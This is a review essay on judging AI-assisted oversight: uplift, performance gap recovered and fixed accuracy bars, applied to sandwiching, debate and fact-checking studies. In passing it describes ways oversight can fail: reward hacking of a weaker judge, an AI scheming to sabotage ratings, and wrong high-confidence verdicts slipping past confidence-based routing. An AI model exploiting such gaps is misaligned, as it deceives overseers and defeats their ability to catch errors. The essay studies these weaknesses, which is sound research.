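# Relative and absolute baselines for judging AI-assisted oversight

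## Three ways to judge whether AI-assisted oversight is good enough

AI-assisted oversight means using AI systems to help people, or weaker AI models, check the work of stronger AI models. It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills needed for a task. Researchers test this help by counting how often supervisors reach the right verdict with it.

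Whether AI help is good enough depends on what the supervisor's score with help is compared to. A researcher can compare it with the same supervisor's score without help, or measure how much of the gap between that unaided score and an expert's score the help closes. Someone with a decision to make may care only whether the score reaches a fixed level, such as 90%. These comparisons can rank the same methods in different orders, and a method that looks adequate on one can look useless or even harmful on another.

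### Why supervisors need help

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard technique for training language models. People rate a model's outputs, and training reinforces the outputs they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human raters could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

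Raters who cannot tell a true answer from a false but plausible one will reward both. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that RLHF would then train models to sound truthful whether or not they are.

The supervisor can also be an AI model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Google DeepMind, 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues consider it a natural path for AI development to have a previous-generation model judge the next one during training. The new model may soon become more capable than its judge. It can then learn to exploit the judge's systematic errors to get high scores for bad work, which researchers call reward hacking.

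AI help looks promising in this situation because the stronger model, or a copy of it, has the knowledge that the supervisor lacks. But using that help is awkward, because the supervisor has to get reliable information from a source it has no independent reason to trust.

### What an oversight experiment consists of

Nobody can check supervisors' verdicts on the tasks where they need help. Researchers therefore use tasks with known answers and deliberately put the supervisor at a disadvantage.

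Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a design called sandwiching in 2021. She suggested taking a model whose ability lies between that of two groups of people, and looking for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the judgments of the more capable one. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) worked out the proposal in detail in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. In their version, the non-experts may use the model but get no help from the experts, who only grade the outcome at the end. For a first trial, they used multiple-choice questions with known answers instead of experts. They acknowledged that without experts it is harder to measure the best performance anyone could have got out of the model.

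The simplified experiment has an overseer, a stronger model, a set of questions with known answers, and a score. The *overseer*, or judge, is the person or weaker model that decides whether the stronger model's output is right or acceptable. The overseer does not see the known answers, called the *ground truth*, while judging. The experimenter uses them to calculate the overseer's accuracy, which is the percentage of verdicts that were right. Many experiments offer two possible answers to each question, so an overseer who guesses at random will be right about half the time. That 50% is the *chance level*, so an accuracy of 55% on these questions is only five points better than guessing.

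Experimenters can make the overseer weaker than the model by choosing exam questions from fields in which the overseer has no training, by withholding a long text that the model can read, or by using a smaller language model as the judge. It is unclear how well any of these represents a person overseeing a superhuman system. An overseer who has not read a story lacks information, but one who can see every line of a proof may still be unable to follow it.

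What the overseer gets in the way of help depends on the oversight method, the procedure under test. Two methods recur throughout this literature.

In debate, two AIs argue against each other before a judge, who decides which answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly.

In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer before a judge, who can ask it questions. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy to compare with debate, and gave the AI a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer.

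### The three formulas

All three measures start from the overseer's accuracy with help. Two of them also need a reference point. The lower reference point, or *floor*, is usually the same overseer's accuracy without help. The upper one, or *ceiling*, can be an expert's accuracy on the same questions, for example.

Uplift is the plainest comparison:

uplift = accuracy with help − accuracy without help

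Uplift is the improvement in an overseer's performance with assistance, measured in percentage points. It grew out of Cotra's proposal, since an experiment built around a less capable group needs to establish how that group performs alone. Bowman and colleagues therefore compared their participants' assisted performance with the same people's unaided performance. Without that comparison, an experimenter cannot separate what the method contributed from what the overseer already knew. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measures each judge's accuracy before the debate begins for this reason.

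Uplift can be misleading when the unaided baseline is weak. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes this "weak baseline problem". If the debaters can quote from a text that the unaided judge never sees, the assisted judge has more information as well as a better procedure. Almost any method that passes on the information should then produce some improvement, so a large uplift is little evidence about whether debate was a good way to pass it on.

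Performance gap recovered, or PGR, puts the improvement in proportion to the room there was for it:

PGR = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A PGR of 0 means no gain over the floor, and a PGR of 1 means the result reached the ceiling. The value is negative if the result falls below the floor and greater than 1 if it passes the ceiling. Burns and colleagues introduced the measure in 2023. It is the right measure of how close a result came to what was attainable, where "attainable" means whatever the experimenter chose as the ceiling.

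PGR divides by the gap between floor and ceiling, so it becomes unstable when that gap is small. A one-point error in measuring the result shifts PGR by 0.025 when the gap is 40 points, but by 0.25 when the gap is four points. If floor and ceiling are equal, PGR is undefined.

A fixed bar needs neither reference point:

the method passes if accuracy with help ≥ bar

An absolute baseline is a fixed level of accuracy that the verdicts must reach, like the pass mark in an exam. It suits someone who has to know whether the verdicts can be relied on. Requiring 90% accuracy is the same as allowing an error rate of 10%. The experiment can't supply this number, so the experimenter has to set it in advance, based on how much harm a wrong verdict would do in use. That harm is slight for a trivia question but may be great for a decision to run unknown code.

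Of the three measures, the bar is arguably closest to what the field says it wants. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes the goal of a sandwiching experiment as getting a non-expert to perform the task reliably and with justified confidence in having done so. An overseer can improve a great deal and still be unreliable. Bowman and colleagues likewise wanted a programme of such experiments to establish whether a strategy suffices and, if it does not, how often it fails and how harmful the failures are likely to be.

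When the floor is the unaided overseer, simple algebra connects the three:

accuracy with help = floor + uplift = floor + PGR × (ceiling − floor)

Anyone who has the floor, the result and the ceiling can compute all three measures. When a publication gives only one, readers lose information: uplift alone doesn't show how well the overseer performed at the start, PGR alone doesn't show how wide the gap was, and a pass alone doesn't show whether the method contributed to it.

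### Judgments and trained models

It matters whether an accuracy figure in this field measures the overseer's judgments or the model trained on those judgments.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues draw a related distinction between two uses of oversight. A developer can use it when a model gives an answer, to catch false statements or bad actions. The overseer's accuracy then directly measures how well the check works. A developer can also use oversight to train a model. In that case the overseer's verdicts become the reward, and the oversight is judged by how the model behaves after training.

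Most debate experiments have scored the judge without training a model. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, say they measure judge accuracy as a proxy for how useful a method would be as a training signal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes one step closer to training. It examines whether a weaker judge gives better reward labels with debate than with consultancy or with the answer alone.

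The proxy can be wrong in both directions. A trained model can turn out better than its labels, because it may already have the relevant knowledge and need only rough guidance to use it, which is the hope behind the work of Burns and colleagues. It can also turn out worse than the judge's initial accuracy suggests, if training teaches it to make the errors that the judge misses.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe an extreme case they call OpenTrust, in which the model chooses its answer freely and the judge always believes it. The judge's accuracy then equals the model's, so with a mostly truthful model, OpenTrust would outscore many serious methods even though it involves no oversight. It is useless as a training signal because a wrong answer earns the same reward as a right one.

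PGR comes from the training side of this divide. Burns and colleagues used no human overseers; a small model took that role. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, who adopted the same procedure, set it out in three steps:

1. Train the small model on ground truth and measure its accuracy. This is the weak performance, the floor.
2. Let the small model label further examples, train a strong model on those labels, and measure the strong model's accuracy. This is the weak-to-strong performance, the result.
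3. Train a strong model on ground truth and measure its accuracy. This is the strong performance that serves as the ceiling.

Computing a PGR for a judge extends the measure beyond its original definition. The unaided judge becomes the floor, the judge with help becomes the result, and an expert or a judge with full information becomes the ceiling. Studies often include these reference points. For instance, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) included a "naive" judge who sees only the question and the possible answers and an "expert" judge who also sees the underlying text.

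PGR is calculated the same way in the extension but measures something different. In the original definition, the weak supervisor gets no help, and any gain comes from the strong model doing better than the labels it learned from. In the extension, no model learns, and the gain comes from the help the supervisor receives. A PGR of 0.5 for a judge is therefore a different finding from a PGR of 0.5 for a trained model, even on the same task.

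### A worked example

Suppose three methods, A, B and C, each assist a different overseer with two-choice questions. The accuracies are invented, and the bar is 90%.

| Method | Without help (floor) | With help | Ceiling | Uplift | PGR | Bar of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 65% | 95% | +10 points | 0.25 | 25 points short |
| B | 88% | 90% | 92% | +2 points | 0.5 | just reaches it |
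| C | 93% | 91% | 97% | −2 points | −0.5 | passes by 1 point |

The methods rank A, B, C by uplift and B, A, C by PGR. They rank C, B, A by accuracy with help, which is the reverse of the uplift order.

Method A gives by far the most help. Its overseer starts five points above chance and ends 15 points above it. But 35% of the verdicts are still wrong, which is too many for anyone to rely on them. For A to reach the bar, its PGR would have to rise from 0.25 to 0.875.

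Method B has a fifth of method A's uplift but twice its PGR, only because B's gap is so narrow that a gain of two points covers half of it. PGR depends heavily on the choice of ceiling. If the experimenter had found a better expert and set B's ceiling at 98%, B's PGR would have dropped to 0.2, below A's, with the same verdicts from the overseer.

Method C passes the bar even though it makes the overseer less accurate. The overseer makes seven errors in a hundred alone and nine with the method. Someone who tests only against the bar will approve C and may well credit it for a success that the overseer would have had by a wider margin without it.

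In a real experiment, changes as small as those under B and C could also be due to chance. On a hundred questions, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of three points, which is more than B's whole uplift and equal to three quarters of its gap. A PGR of 0.5 from such a sample would be close to meaningless, though it would look as precise as one from a gap of 40 points.

The best method depends on its purpose. A researcher who wants a method to develop further might well choose A, which can gain 30 more points before reaching its ceiling, compared with two for B. Someone who needs dependable verdicts immediately should use the overseer from C without AI assistance.

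## People assisted by a chatbot or a fact-checking model

In the first sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave people a chatbot and let them use it however they liked. Participants answered four-choice questions from two sets, MMLU and QuALITY, where guessing gets 25% right. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY tests reading comprehension, and each question is about a story of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, which is too little time to read the story.

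The chatbot was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful. It had broad knowledge but often made mistakes, and it could state false claims confidently. Participants could ask it anything and restart the conversation when they distrusted it. They learned the right answer after each question, feedback that a real overseer would not have.

Ten people took part, five on each task, and the published results cover four people per task. Each person answered 100 questions with the chatbot and then a different 100 without it.

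| | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, plain prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Expert (published estimate) | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| Uplift (own arithmetic) | +18.2 points | +28.2 points |
| PGR (own arithmetic) | 0.55 | 0.63 |

Under the best prompting, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and a scoring model picked the most promising attempt.

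The PGR for MMLU is a rough estimate because its 90% ceiling is a guess at what a committee of experts would score. If the true figure were 95%, the PGR would drop to 0.48 (own arithmetic).

The assisted participants fell short of a fixed bar of 90% accuracy on both tasks, getting almost one answer in four wrong. They were also overconfident. Bowman and colleagues combined the four participants' answers in a vote that gave more weight to confident answers. When the combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was wrong 19% of the time on MMLU and 12% on QuALITY.

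On MMLU, the same vote raises accuracy from 75.4% to 78.0% with the chatbot and from 57.2% to 66.0% without it. Uplift therefore falls to 12 points and PGR to 0.50, even though the assisted verdicts have improved. On QuALITY, the vote barely changes unassisted accuracy (50.0%) but raises assisted accuracy substantially, to 86.0%, so uplift rises to 36 points and PGR to 0.83. With 100 questions per condition, the standard error of these uplifts is about six points (all own arithmetic). The 36-point uplift on QuALITY is well above that, but the 12-point uplift on MMLU is only about two standard errors from zero.

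### How people and time limits set the floor

Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants in each group because that person did far better than the others without the chatbot (84% against an average of 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY). The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but thought it more likely that the two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. Both had outscored the model, so they did not fit a design for people who know less than the model they oversee.

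The exclusion makes sense for that purpose, but it lowers the unassisted baseline. With all five participants, the unassisted averages would have been about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY (own calculation). Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusion also made it harder for them to observe cases where the chatbot doesn't help at all.

On QuALITY, the time limit affects scores much more than the choice of participants does. Reading a story would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes. The questions are not especially hard for people who have read the story, and the "expert" score of 93.5% comes from readers without a time limit. The chatbot made people much better at answering in five minutes, but they still scored below those readers, by 16.7 points individually and by 7.5 points when they voted (own arithmetic).

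Whether the five-minute floor is fair depends on whether overseers will be short of time in practice. Buck Shlegeris (2024) argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that they will. He describes an AI that takes so many actions that people don't have time to understand each one, though they could understand any one of them if they spent long enough on it. A programmer, for example, could eventually establish whether an AI's change to some software opens a security hole, but couldn't do this for thousands of changes a week. Shlegeris considers this situation more central than the one he says discussions of scalable oversight tend to picture, in which people are unable to understand the AI's actions.

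Developers overseeing AI actions have to decide how much human time to spend on each one. AI help is valuable if it produces better verdicts in the same time, or equally good verdicts in less. Experiments should therefore compare methods using the same amount of human time. Otherwise, assisted overseers might do better only because they had more time.

The QuALITY experiment roughly meets this standard, since participants had five minutes with or without the chatbot. The MMLU experiment had no timer. Participants exchanged an average of 10.9 turns with the chatbot on each question and restarted the conversation twice, so some of the 18.2 points may come from spending more time. Probably few do, because participants working alone could not look anything up, and thinking longer rarely supplies a missing fact about law or medicine.

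Shlegeris suggests that if very capable models can learn from fewer examples, developers might do best to collect far fewer verdicts and spend much more on each. Five minutes would then be too short a limit for QuALITY, and the right floor would be closer to the untimed 93.5% than to the timed 48.6%.

### Accepting the model's answer

A developer who finds people too slow or inaccurate could do without them and accept the model's answers, so the model's accuracy on its own is a second baseline. Bowman's assisted participants also beat this baseline, by about 10 points on both tasks under the best prompting and by about 18 points under the plain prompt (own arithmetic). The margin depends on the prompt, so an experimenter who makes little effort to get good answers from the model will exaggerate what the people contributed.

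People assisted by a model can beat the model alone without catching any of its errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed Bowman's conversations and found that on MMLU, participants were significantly less likely to be right when they went beyond a single turn with the chatbot. This suggested that a simple strategy could explain some of the gain, in which participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the chatbot's answer.

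A rough estimate of what that strategy could achieve assumes that participants either know an answer or guess among the four choices. To score 57.2% alone, they must know about 43% of the answers. If they defer on the other 57% of questions to a model that gets 57.2% of them right, they will score 75.6% in total (own arithmetic). The real participants scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because the model was probably weaker on the questions that people found hard. But it means that an uplift of 18 points is not evidence that people were distinguishing the model's good answers from its bad ones. The strategy will also become less useful for oversight, because its advantage over the model alone shrinks as models come to know everything their overseers know.

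Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment on topics that participants would know little about. They gave 192 people two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The chatbot got 75% right when asked directly. Participants got 55% right alone and 71% after talking to it. The 16-point uplift was similar to Bowman's on MMLU, but this time participants scored four points below the model, so they would have done better to accept all its direct answers without a conversation.

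More time did not solve the problem in a second study, where 106 freelancers saw an AI's answer to each question and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. One group also received AI-written suggestions for what to check. That group averaged 73% accuracy and the other group averaged 74%, while the AI's answers were right 75% of the time.

### Fact-checkers at Google DeepMind

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested AI help with checking whether a chatbot's statements are true, a job developers already need people to do. The study used 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written in answer to users, and treated the majority verdict of three raters specially trained in fact-checking as ground truth.

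Jain and colleagues also built an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of valid runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Raters recruited online, without fact-checking expertise, were right on 75.1%. A majority vote of five or six raters per sentence was right on 80.6% according to the main text, or 84.7% according to an appendix, both lower than the AI's accuracy.

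The raters, however, did better than the AI where it was unsure. On the 280 sentences for which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it scored 60.5% and the raters' majority vote scored 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore sent those sentences to people and kept the AI's verdict on the rest. This combination scored 89.3%, higher than either the AI or the raters alone.

They then tried nine kinds of AI help on the low-confidence sentences, each with a separate group of raters. The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters for the conditions with published figures.

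| What the raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | | |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The above plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (own arithmetic) |
| Two reports for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | | |
| *AI alone, for comparison* | 60.5% | 100% | 0% |

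A figure caption in the paper gives the accuracy of raters without help as 69.3%, but the accuracies in the last two columns average about 67.4%, so the correct figure is almost certainly 67.3%.

Only search results with selected quotations improved raters' scores by a statistically significant amount (6.0 points). The expert verdicts are the ground truth, so there is no expert score to use as a ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, PGR would be 0.18 (own calculation). The two opposed reports, a one-turn form of debate, left raters slightly below their unassisted score. The remaining five kinds of help combined reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores in other ways, and their small gains could have been due to chance.

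All nine forms of assistance made raters slower. Raters took longest when they were given only search results, and quotations also slowed them considerably. The 6.0-point difference therefore compares assisted raters with unassisted raters who spent less time. An employer could have used the extra hours to have more unassisted raters judge each item and combined their answers by vote.

### What an average can hide

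Raters who saw the AI's full reasoning and verdicts scored 2.5 points higher than raters without help, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even a statistically significant gain of that size would have been misleading, because the average hides two opposite effects. These raters scored 14.7 points higher when the AI's verdict was right and about 16.5 points lower when it was wrong (own arithmetic). The AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences, so the two effects nearly cancel.

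Sophie Bridgers, one of the researchers, described the pattern in her talk *Scalable Oversight*. Assistance improves people's results overall but makes them do worse on the cases the AI gets wrong. She calls this over-trust, also known as over-reliance. It is the worst failure for an overseer, whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes. Raters also under-trusted the AI, rejecting 14% of its correct verdicts even when they had the full report.

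The more accurate the AI is, the less the average uplift reflects raters' losses on its mistakes. If the same gains and losses applied to an AI that was right 87.7% of the time, the average uplift would be about 11 points (own arithmetic). Raters would still be 16.5 points worse at recognising its mistakes, but there would be too few mistakes to affect the overall score much. Nobody measured reliance at that level of accuracy, and people might well defer even more to an AI that accurate.

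Raters over-relied on the AI even though the interface warned them in several places that it could mislead them. Paying a bonus for accuracy did not reduce this over-reliance.

Withholding the AI's conclusions did work. Raters who saw only search results and quotations improved when the AI was right and did no worse when it was wrong. One reason may be that the evidence was often sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by the AI's final verdict, not by the quality of its evidence, so their results don't show how raters would do with bad evidence.

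### Sending people only the doubtful cases

To measure how much quotations would improve the combined system, Jain and colleagues collected enough new ratings for a majority vote. Raters with quotations reached 84.5% by vote on the 280 doubtful sentences. Combining their votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave 91.3% on the whole set, which was 3.6 points above the AI alone and 10.7 above the raters' unassisted vote (own arithmetic, using 80.6%). This was the first arrangement to exceed 90%.

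That result is less reliable because the new ratings came from a pool that included people who had already practised the task. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which tends to inflate the accuracy figure.

With practice, raters improved enough that quotations no longer made a significant difference. In a later wave, raters without help scored 74.1% on the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3%. The full report with confidence scores reduced their accuracy to 70.0%. The combined system reached 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with quotations. Measured by uplift, quotations had stopped being useful, although the system's accuracy had barely changed and was above the 90% bar with or without them.

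Routing by confidence also limits what people can contribute. About three quarters of the errors that remained at 91.3% were in confident AI verdicts that the system never showed to a person, so even flawless raters would have raised the total only to about 93.5% (own arithmetic). If an AI deliberately gave wrong verdicts with high confidence, no person would review them.

### A hundred experiments on people with AI

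The DeepMind raters could outdo the AI only on sentences where it was weak, which is typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments covered many kinds of work with AI, but few involved overseeing it. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together, which gave 370 comparisons.

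To combine results from different tasks, the meta-analysis expresses each difference in standard deviations, a measure called Hedges' *g*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. They did worse, by 0.23, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Both results were statistically significant, though they varied widely between experiments.

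There is nothing paradoxical about passing one test and failing the other. When the AI is the better of the two,

gain over the better one = uplift − (AI alone − person alone)

so the combination falls behind the AI whenever the uplift is smaller than the AI's original lead. Two examples from a single set of experiments, which Vaccaro and colleagues use to illustrate their findings, show the difference. The AI had the same accuracy in both.

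| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Uplift | Gain over the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

I calculated the last two columns myself. The AI helped people more on the hotel reviews, but using both a person and an AI was worthwhile only on the birds.

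A person who follows the AI on some questions but not others, choosing no better than at random, will score between what the person and the AI would each score alone. If the person is weak and the AI is strong, that score can be far above the person's own but will be below the AI's. To beat both, the person must be able to tell when the AI is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. Their averages fit this explanation. Combinations beat the better partner by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, and fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was better.

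This is discouraging for AI-assisted oversight, which is meant for cases where the AI is better at the task than the person. Human-AI combinations also showed performance losses on tasks that involve deciding among fixed options, as an overseer usually does. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference on average.

More capable AI has not changed the pattern so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined 420 papers on generative AI and found that people working with AI showed an average gain of 0.53 over people alone, but a loss of 0.35 against the better of people alone and AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, with only small human checks, so the exact values deserve some caution. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, so more than nine in ten can't show whether the person was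 needed.

### Why people might stay in the loop anyway

Better performance by the AI alone does not by itself justify leaving people out of oversight. Vaccaro and colleagues defend the comparison with people alone for situations where full automation is impossible for legal, ethical or safety reasons, and where an AI does not share human values.

An AI's accuracy on a test shows how it behaves on questions like those in the test. Jain and colleagues point out that more advanced AIs might learn to scheme and sabotage the rating process. Such an AI could answer ordinary questions accurately and mislead only where it had something to gain. It would score very well, and if it were its own overseer, nobody would be there to notice the misleading answers. If the AI can't be trusted to oversee itself, the choice is between a person with help and a person without it, which is the comparison used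 to measure uplift.

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues' other argument concerns values. In an online post about the research, they discuss it with a critic who doubts that people will always have to be consulted. The critic argues that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a committee of humans would say about a proposal, and that the committee would not need to meet if the prediction were accurate. Bridgers replies that establishing the predictions' accuracy would itself take human input, though she concedes that less might be needed afterwards. Her reply seems right, but it supports occasional checks by people much more clearly than it supports involving a person in every verdict.

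Distrust of the AI is a good reason to keep a person involved, and the help that person receives should then be judged by how well people do with and without it when the AI is wrong, rather than by average uplift. By this standard, the quotations in the DeepMind study did no harm (64.0% with them, 61.5% without), while people did much worse with the full report. In Recchia's first study, reading arguments for both answers before the conversation did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but an exploratory analysis found that it helped when the chatbot was wrong.

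Even these figures probably overstate how well people can oversee AI, because the AIs in both studies made mistakes without trying to deceive anyone. Many of Recchia's participants who overruled a wrong chatbot did so after questioning it until it contradicted itself. Recchia and colleagues note that this approach would probably fail against a model that was good at deception and stayed consistent.

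## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Bowman's participants had five minutes with a story that takes up to half an hour to read. Several of the best-known debate experiments use stories from the same collection, QuALITY, but restrict the judge further, usually to a few quotations. Two debaters who can read the whole story argue for different answers to a question about it. They can show the judge quotations, and the software confirms that the quoted words are in the story. The judge picks one of the two answers, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

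The wrong answer is usually the one that earlier readers found most tempting. Most of the stories are science fiction, so general knowledge is little help with the questions.

### One and two turns of argument

The earliest of these experiments gave judges limited access to the story. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 freelance writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations. The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds per question and could search the story during that time.

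The workers alternated between three conditions. With the story alone, they answered 62.5% to 70.2% of questions correctly, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. With the quotations added, they answered 72.3% to 74.0% correctly, and with the arguments added as well, 67.7% to 71.7%. The quotations therefore raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, and the arguments then lowered it by 2 to 5 (own arithmetic). Parrish and colleagues concluded that the arguments had no clear effect.

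One possible reason was that the writers worked independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in a misleading argument. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments. This time the judges were the better-performing half of a pilot group of 32, and they had up to five minutes per judgment. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with the opening arguments and 72.2% with the counter-arguments as well. They abstained on 7% to 8% of questions. None of the differences was statistically significant.

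In this experiment, the judges without arguments already had the quotations, because the earlier experiment had shown that quotations help. This made the floor unusually demanding and isolated the effect of the arguments, which was −2.0 points in the first round and −2.6 after the second (own arithmetic).

### People debating people

Michael and colleagues let the judge see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. They recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, to serve as both debaters and judges. Judges could question the debaters and extend the debate for as many rounds as they found useful, with a small deduction from their score for doing so.

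The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people. When GPT-4 argued both sides, human judges were right in 78% of 87 debates. The difference could be due to chance.

The study did not test unaided judges separately, but each judge stated a probability for each answer before the debate began. In 91% of the debates this was between 45% and 55%, so 50% is a reasonable floor. Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 92.5% by asking the debaters, who had read the story, whether the official answer was correct. With this floor and ceiling, the uplift is 34 points and the PGR is 0.80 for human debaters, compared with 28 points and 0.66 for GPT-4 (our arithmetic). Judge accuracy in the human debates was six points below a 90% bar. Even when judges were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time.

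Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons why debate did better here than in Parrish's experiments. Their debaters always had to expect another round of criticism, which may have discouraged lying, and judges could ask for clarification. Judges also had to rely on the debaters, whereas someone who can skim the story may learn more from it than from the arguments and so pay the arguments little attention.

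That last difference also affects the measured uplift. Parrish's judges started at between 62% and 75% accuracy and Michael's at about 50%, so Michael's would have shown a much larger uplift even if both groups had ended at 84%.

### AI debaters before AI and human judges

Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. In their main comparison, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated for three rounds, with arguments limited to 150 words. The model wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a second model without access to the story chose the most persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo gave one set of verdicts, and 21 trained human judges gave another.

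| | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only (floor) | 48% | 60% |
| After debate | 75.6% | 88% |
| With the full story (ceiling) | 92.5% | 89% |
| Uplift (own arithmetic) | +27.6 points | +28 points |
| PGR (own arithmetic) | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Bar of 90% (own arithmetic) | 14.4 points short | 2 points short |

The AI judge was wrong about 24 times in a hundred and the people only 12 times, even though the two kinds of judge look equally successful when measured by uplift. The people ended up more accurate because they started out more accurate.

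PGR does separate the two. For the AI judge, Khan and colleagues report a similar value of about 60% on a set of 400 questions. The human value of 0.97 is much less reliable, because they didn't test people who had read the story. They took the 89% from the original QuALITY study and describe it as a lower bound, since they had kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. With Michael's estimate of 92.5% as the ceiling, the human PGR drops to 0.86, and with a ceiling of 100% it drops to 0.70 (own arithmetic).

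The human floor is also uncertain, since it comes from a separate set of 24 questions, but it barely affects PGR. When a result is this close to the ceiling, PGR depends almost entirely on where the ceiling is. Lowering the floor from 60% to 50% would raise uplift from 28 points to 38 but leave PGR at 0.97 (own arithmetic).

Pooling several people's verdicts on each question raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%, depending on how the votes were weighted. Against the borrowed ceiling of 89%, that would be a PGR of 1.21 to 1.31 (own arithmetic), which would imply that people did better without the story than with it. Comparing groups with individual readers is unfair, but the result is another sign that the ceiling is too low.

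The pooled verdicts do pass a 90% bar. When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, 94% were right, which also passes. But these verdicts covered only 65% of the questions, so an overseer would need another way to handle the rest.

### How hiding the text lowers the floor

Hiding the story creates the weak baseline problem that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe. A judge who can rely only on the wording of the answers starts near chance, while the ceiling is around 90%. Most of that gap of about 40 points comes from missing facts, so a search tool that found the right paragraph, or an honest summary, would close much of it.

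A simple model shows that debate could raise a judge's accuracy considerably just by delivering facts. Suppose that a debate sometimes produces a decisive quotation, which the judge always recognises, and that the judge otherwise guesses between two answers. If this happens on half the questions, accuracy will be 75%, about what Khan's AI judge achieved. Matching Michael's 84% would take a decisive quotation on 68% of questions, and matching the 88% of Khan's human judges would take one on 76% (own arithmetic). Real debates are messier, but accuracy in the model rises 25 to 38 points above chance without the judge ever having to detect a bad argument.

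Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations contributed. Their AI judge was least accurate when debaters could only argue and most accurate when they could only quote. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because it helped the debater with the wrong answer. The researchers kept the arguments in the main experiment because this was more natural for human judges. If the floor were the judge with quotations alone, the uplift from the full debate would be negative, as it was in Parrish's experiments. The human judges may also have depended more on quotations than on arguments, since 81% of those who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

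Longer debates did not help Khan's AI judge, which was most accurate after one or two rounds. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates. Most of the benefit may come from the evidence each side presents at the start, although the models may instead have been poor at rebuttal.

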